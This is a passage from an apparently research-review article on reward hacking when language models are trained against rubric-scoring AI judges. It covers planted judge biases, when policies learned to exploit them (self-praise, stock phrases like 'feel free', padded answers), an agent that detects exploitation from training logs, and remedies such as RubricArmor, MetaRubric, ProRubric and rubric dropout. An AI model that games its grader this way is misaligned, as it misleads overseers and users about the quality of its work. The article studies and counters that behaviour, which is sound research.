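The policy was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and its total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two, it did not learn to add blessings to instruction-following answers or to use the fixed format for medical ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the untrained policy produced these features too rarely for training to reinforce them.

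The researchers dated the onset to the earliest step at which the average gap between the total and clean scores exceeded a threshold and the feature appeared in at least a set share of the highest-scoring responses. A gap of 0.10, for example, means that one response in five earns the bonus. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

The odds ratio in the table measures the association between the feature and success in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. If 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones contained the feature, the odds ratio would be (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means the feature was less common in successful responses. The last column gives the trained policy's score on HealthBench, except for the VerInstruct runs, where it gives the score on IFBench,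 a test of instruction following.

| Training data | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Untrained policy | – | – | 31.7 |
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Untrained policy | – | – | 42.8 |
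| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner if the feature was more common in successful responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues explain that the clean score then reinforces the feature along with the good response it belongs to, so the feature becomes more common and the policy has more chances to get the bonus. The policy found the biases in the same order when they changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0. But there were only three runs per dataset, and a feature that was common at the start would also be easier to find, whether or not it was related to success.

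Self-praise took longest to appear on both datasets but did the most damage, leaving each policy scoring well below the untrained one. The other exploited biases also lowered scores compared with clean training, although on HealthBench the policies still ended slightly above where they began. Self-praise also occurs without planted biases, as in the policy that Liu and Wang trained with Rubric-ARM.

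The problem could easily have gone unnoticed on a general benchmark. The VerInstruct policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on Arena Hard, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may reward some of the same habits.

Once the policy had discovered a feature, its use usually rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. Only the fixed format spread slowly. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format correctly 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The format therefore seems to have spread slowly because the model had trouble producing it. A more capable policy might not have that difficulty, which is a reason not to assume that larger models would exploit their judges more slowly.

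CHERRL is better suited to studying how exploitation unfolds than how common it is. Its bonus is large, since a clean score above 0.5 already counted as success, and it rewards one clear feature, whereas ordinary judges have many smaller, overlapping biases. The clean judge is also a language model with biases, so quality may have dropped even when the clean score is stable, though a falling score is good evidence of harm.

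### Detecting exploitation from training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues used the known onsets to test an automatic detector, a language-model agent that reads the logs of a training run. It has access to the prompts, responses, total scores and rubrics, but not the clean score or the planted bias. The agent compares early responses with late ones, hypothesizes what has changed, and counts how often the suspected feature appears at different steps. It then searches more closely around the point where the feature becomes common.

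The best version missed the six reference onsets by 20 steps on average. Most of the total error came from the fixed format, where the agent chose step 383 and the reference was 301. That format spread so gradually that different thresholds put its onset anywhere from 301 to 443. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also found exploitation in every run, but its estimates were off by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on the model it used. A simpler monitor, which judged selected checkpoints one at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores did not help.

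Comparing only the beginning and end of a run can give a badly wrong date for when a habit began. In the VerInstruct run, an early version of the agent did this for particular words and put the onset at step 631, when the habit was already everywhere, instead of step 116.

The agent often identified when the change happened but misdescribed it. In the HealthBench run that rewarded the phrase "feel free", one version of the agent blamed longer responses and another blamed self-praise, although both had noticed the phrase. A developer who trusted either explanation might fix the wrong problem. Because all six runs contained exploitation, this test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a run without it.

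### Rubrics compared with preference-trained reward models

None of these experiments trains the same policy with a rubric and with a preference-trained reward model to see which the policy exploits more. Viswanathan, Zhang and their colleagues compared the two kinds of reward, but mainly by how well the trained policies performed. A policy can perform well because its reward is more informative or because its reward is harder to exploit.

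Rubric rewards and learned reward models fail in a similar way. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), policies trained on rubrics first got better and then worse at tasks unlike those in training. Earlier work had found the same rise and decline with learned reward models. Shan and Shao describe the exploitation of rubrics as overfitting to one fixed set of criteria, a description that also fits the exploitation of a single reward model.

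In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B against Bradley–Terry reward models for 200 steps on clinical counselling and, separately, on creative writing. The reward models' scores kept rising in both runs, but scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for writing. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

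The writing result is hard to compare with the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where training on rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's score on what appears to be the same writing benchmark from 27.9 to 35.0. That gain is measured from the untrained policy to the fully trained one, while Baldo and colleagues report a fall from a peak. The rubric-trained policy may also have peaked and then declined, and the policy trained on the reward model may still have finished above its starting point. The policies also differ greatly in size.

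There are arguments on both sides about whether rubrics or preference-trained reward models are safer. Baldo and colleagues defend preference-trained reward models because a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, whereas preferences can reflect qualities that are hard to put into words. The medical policies of Mahmoud and colleagues illustrate this weakness of rubrics, since almost no criterion penalised bloated answers. But a reward model that can learn unstated preferences can also learn accidental ones, such as a preference for the word "galactic", which presumably nobody who compared the stories meant to reward.

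Some flaws are easier to find in a rubric than in a reward model that outputs a single number. Anyone can calculate before training how much of a rubric's weight goes to criteria that a response meets just by including something, and can check a suspicious score one criterion at a time. With a reward model, developers usually have to infer what it rewards from the policy's behaviour. However, the preferences of the judge that applies the rubric are no easier to see than a reward model's. For example, the rubric doesn't show that the judge gives higher scores to responses containing a phrase such as "feel free".

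## Ways to make a rubric harder to exploit

In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger judge made fewer errors but couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Developers can also change the criteria before or during training, change how they combine the criteria into a score, or stop the policy from predicting which criteria will count.

### Repairing the criteria before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, attack a rubric before any policy trains on it. Their method, RubricArmor, begins with a rubric that a language model wrote from the prompt alone, then repeats three steps:

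1. An attacker model writes a complete response that should meet every criterion but still fail the task, and names the fault.
2. A judge checks the response against the rubric. If it meets every criterion, another model, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
3. If it is, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the flawed response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

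The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the capital, so the response gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location. For the pasta question, an attacker could submit the earlier answer that met all three criteria but made a false claim about salt.

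RubricArmor mainly addresses incomplete rubrics, but it can also prevent some judge errors. When an attack succeeds because the judge misreads a vague criterion, the repair model can state the requirement more precisely.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The repairs raised the judge's average accuracy in picking the better response from 70.1% to 77.1%. Rubrics refined by comparing good responses, as in *Chasing the Tail*, reached 74.0%. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing a response, and 72.8% when it wrote responses without trying to make them bad.

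The effect on trained policies was smaller. Yang and colleagues trained three policies on 2,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-4.1 judging the results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena Hard, corrected for style, rose from 53.5% to 54.1% after training with the unrepaired rubrics and to 56.6% with the repaired ones. They call such gains indirect evidence of less reward hacking, but they compared only the finished policies, so they can't show whether reward and quality diverged during training.

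The attacker looks for serious failures that earn full marks, but a policy can also raise its score through smaller faults. For example, padding that makes each answer slightly worse would probably not count as a serious failure. If the model that confirms faults makes a mistake, that mistake can also become a new criterion in the rubric. Repairing a rubric takes several rounds of model calls, but this happens only once per prompt. The compute used levels off after the third round, which suggests that for many prompts no attack led to a revision.

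### Revising the criteria during training

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use the policy's responses during training to look for criteria missing from the rubric. At each training step, they sample eight responses per prompt from the current policy and eight from a comparison model, either the policy before training or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the responses in pairs and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, they add about eight of these to the human-written criteria for that step's reward.

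The researchers support the method with a bound. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them. The error in the direction of the training update is then at most

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi \rVert^2}\;\sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

If the missing criteria have weights of 3 and 2, adding the first lowers the total missing weight from 5 to 2. The bound assumes that every added criterion is part of true quality, but an example from Rezaei and colleagues shows how this can fail. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric mentions only that limewater turns milky. The researchers give "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable addition that the rubric would overlook. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion for this remark would reward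 a mistake.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 3,400 general and expert prompts. They report improvements of up to 8% over using the human-written rubrics alone. Their tests included held-out rubrics, Arena Hard and GPQA-Diamond.

Comparing the policy with its version from the previous step worked about as well as comparing it with the untrained policy. A policy changes very little in one step, so responses from the two versions are almost like samples from the same model. The benefit may come more from noticing how responses vary than from catching new bad habits. If every response already ended in self-praise, the comparison would not reveal that habit.

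The method addresses incomplete rubrics but not judge errors, since the same judge applies the new criteria. It is also expensive because it requires o3-mini comparisons at every step and nearly doubles the number of criteria the judge has to check on the general prompts, which started with about ten each.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) focuses on judge errors. In one case, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit anyway.

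To see how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, GPT-4o mini kept 93.1% of the credits and GPT-5.4 mini kept 95.0%. The required content therefore had surprisingly little influence on the verdicts, although some deletions may have left traces of it.

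In their method, MetaRubric, the judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1. They measure whether the response meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content at all, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest counts, so scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 earn 0.1. The reward for the whole response is

$$R = \min(\text{rubric score},\ \text{support for all claims}) \times \frac{1+Q}{2}$$

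where Q is the lowest of three ratings for relevance, coherence and concision. With a rubric score of 0.9, support of 0.8 and a Q of 0.4, the reward is 0.56. Padding can therefore cost up to half the reward even if no criterion forbids it. The policy earns a further reward if a small model can answer factual questions about the case from the response alone.

After each stage of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, but never lets an optional criterion outrank an essential one. It also rewrites vague criteria, such as by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Each rewrite must improve agreement with a panel of reference judges and keep the original meaning, so this step can't add missing requirements.

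The table shows accuracy on PubMedQA and the accuracy score on the hardest part of HealthBench. PubMedQA is a set of research questions that experts answered with yes, no or maybe. Dr. GRPO is a variant of the training algorithm and doesn't change the rubric.

| Training | PubMedQA, Qwen3-4B | PubMedQA, Qwen3-8B | PubMedQA, Gemma | HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 44.2 | 48.0 | 8.8 |
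| GRPO | 72.4 | 70.0 | 51.6 | 10.6 |
| Dr. GRPO | 76.6 | 76.4 | 70.8 | 13.3 |
| MetaRubric | 78.4 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 13.0 |

Fan and Yoon emphasise MetaRubric's gains of 6 to 20 points over ordinary GRPO on PubMedQA. Switching the algorithm to Dr. GRPO, with no other change, achieved most of that gain, and MetaRubric leads Dr. GRPO by 0.4 to 1.8 points, with one run each. MetaRubric uses ordinary GRPO, so combining it with Dr. GRPO might do better than either alone.

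Fan and Yoon also trained a new policy with the finished rubric from the start. It scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, far below the full method and below ordinary GRPO. They conclude that the sequence of updates matters, because an untrained policy may learn little from criteria that suit a late stage of training. Keeping the evidence checks but freezing the rubric's wording and weights scored about 9.9, so the checks alone didn't beat ordinary GRPO either. MetaRubric needs extra scores for every criterion, a panel of reference judges, and a second version of each prompt with one fact changed.

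### Stopping easy criteria from making up for a critical one

Even a perfect judge with a complete list of criteria can score the worse response higher if the score is the sum of the points. Suppose a medical rubric has one critical criterion worth 5 points, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, and five easy ones worth 2 points each, such as a reminder to drink water. A response that meets all the easy criteria but misses the critical one earns 10/15, or 0.67, while a response that meets the critical criterion and one easy one earns 7/15, or 0.47.

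*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that a policy trained on a sum of criterion scores has an incentive to collect the easy points, because the points for a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet. The researchers tested this before training by editing a model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

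Their remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In an emergency, these might be ruling out dangers, investigating the cause and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its total weight W only if the response meets every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{k \in g} c_k}{\sum_g W_g}$$

Suppose the critical criterion and two easy ones form a group with a total weight of 9, and the other three form a group with a weight of 6. The response that misses the critical criterion drops from 10/15 to 6/15. One that completes only the critical group earns 9/15 with or without grouping, so it moves from second place to first. But the earlier response, which meets the critical criterion and one easy one, drops from 7/15 to zero because it completes neither group. Under strict grouping, a response loses as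 much for omitting a reminder as for omitting emergency advice. In practice, the judge gives one verdict per group based on a short description of it, which may be less strict.

Each description also ends with a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric therefore fills some gaps in the rubric as well as changing the sum, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors.

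The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on the two sets of HealthBench criteria described earlier, averaged over three runs for each trained policy.

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Conversation criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, maximum length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
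| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Tripling the critical weight would put the right response ahead in the invented example, 17/25 to 10/25, but it didn't help in training, perhaps because each easy criterion still added to the reward. Changing how the criteria were combined did help, even with their wording unchanged. One overall rating, with no grouping, did as well as ProRubric, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' preference for a single rating. In science, however, grouping or rating the original criteria recovered little of the loss, and ProRubric's rewritten groups worked better.

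In reply to a parent's message, "My baby has a fever", for example, the policy trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, while the ProRubric policy wrote 5,300 characters and met both. On average, though, ProRubric recovered less than 40% of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Its responses were still more than three times as long as the untrained policy's, partly because the groups' scores are still summed, so extra material can raise the total by completing another group.

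Imitation worked better on these two measures than any rubric reward. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate responses that had each scored best out of six on a rubric. The model scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria and matched ProRubric on HealthBench's conversation criteria. But its score on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, fell by 5.7 points, while ProRubric's hardly changed.

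ProRubric groups the criteria once per prompt, before training. The researchers did not measure how much the new format adds to the judge's cost during training.

### Hiding criteria at random

A rubric that stays the same throughout training lets a policy rely on one trick, such as opening every answer with a summary to satisfy a criterion about organisation. *Rubric Dropout* makes the trick less reliable by leaving out a random share of each rubric's criteria at each step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares them with each other.

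Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of counting at each training step, and a response scores 3 points above its group's average when every criterion counts. If one criterion provides the whole lead, the lead is 3 in half of the steps and zero in the rest. If six criteria provide half a point each, the lead is nearly always between 0.5 and 2.5. The lead averages 1.5 in both cases but varies much more in the first, so training should reinforce a single trick less steadily than broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

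The same noise also affects criteria whose influence is justified. In the ambulance example, the critical criterion would be absent half the time, and when it was, the policy could earn reward only from the easy ones. The researchers suggest exempting some criteria but haven't tested this.

One study trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, using rewards from a "proxy" judge, GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, the proxy and a "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored responses to other prompts from HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. The difference between their scores shows how much the proxy overrates the policy's responses. The gold judge costs about 20 times as much as the proxy, so using it for every reward would be expensive.

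Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. The table compares training without dropout to training with about half the criteria hidden. The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Task and model size | Criteria hidden | Peak gold score | Later gold score | Proxy minus gold |
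|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medicine, 8B | Half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Medicine, 4B | None | 27.9 | 23.2 | 46.9 |
| Medicine, 4B | Half | 28.8 | 26.2 | 44.4 |
| Science, 8B | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science, 8B | Half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |
| Science, 4B | None | 63.2 | 41.6 | 46.6 |
| Science, 4B | Half | 63.4 | 43.7 | 43.2 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In every row of the table, stopping at the peak would have given a better policy than continuing to train. But a developer needs some independent signal to find that peak, and dropout is useful mainly when there isn't one. Hiding 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than hiding none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

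The largest gain in medicine, 3 points for the 4B policy, doesn't look reliable. A second run with the same dropout setting averaged 23.1, slightly below the 23.2 without dropout. Most other settings had only one run. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing because it is larger than the difference between the two medical runs with dropout.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria. One medical rubric has a criterion for linking an injury to loose ligaments and another for the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If training drops each one independently half the time, at least one remains in three quarters of the steps. Dropping similar criteria together raised the reported gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8 again comes from the 4B medical policy, but in an earlier pair of runs in that setting, dropping similar criteria together scored lower than independent dropout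 (25.1 against 26.2).

Random dropout requires no extra calls to the judge, so it needs far less computation than the other remedies. It makes flaws in the judge and the rubric harder to exploit, but doesn't fix them. In the main comparisons, it also reduced the share of criteria that the proxy judge credited and the gold judge rejected.

### Whether a remedy only moves the target

If another model scores the trained policy's responses, a remedy may seem to work because the responses now suit that model's preferences instead of the training judge's. This objection applies to the evidence for all five methods, because models or answer keys, not people, assessed the responses.

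| Method | Main model scoring the trained policy | Tests with an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | GPT-4.1 | None |
| Online elicitation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPQA-Diamond, GSM8K |
| MetaRubric | GPT-5.5 | PubMedQA |
| ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MedQA, GPQA-Diamond |
| Random dropout | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None |

A policy can't directly learn to exploit the mistakes of a gold judge, which never supplies its reward. It can still learn habits, such as a confident tone, that mislead both the gold judge and the training judge, so a higher gold score doesn't prove that quality improved.

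The objection is more serious when the scoring model also helped to build the rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and scored the results. When a different model wrote the groups, the score on the physicians' criteria was 38.1, compared with 39.8 in the matching run, so this overlap explains little of the gain. GPT-5.6-luna, which had no part in training, also scored ProRubric above the weighted sum, by 20.3 to 14.4. But it gave a slightly higher score, 22.4, to the version that grouped the original criteria, so the evidence that grouping helps is stronger than the evidence for how the grouped versions rank.

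Answer keys avoid the problem, but they test only part of what matters. A multiple-choice exam such as MedQA can't measure whether a long reply makes the advice to call an ambulance hard to find. On MedQA, the weighted sum lowered the policy's score from 65.2 to 62.6, while ProRubric kept it at 65.1.

Judges without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric improved on the untrained policy. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric policy in about two thirds of the pairs where it had a clear preference, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 80%.

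Physicians could settle this by comparing the two policies' responses without knowing which policy wrote which. The researchers checked DeepSeek-V4-Pro against existing physician labels. It agreed with physicians at 0.62, while physicians agreed with one another at 0.65. On the theme HealthBench calls "complex responses", the figures were 0.45 and 0.57. Like the expert labels in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, these labels don't cover responses from policies trained on a rubric.
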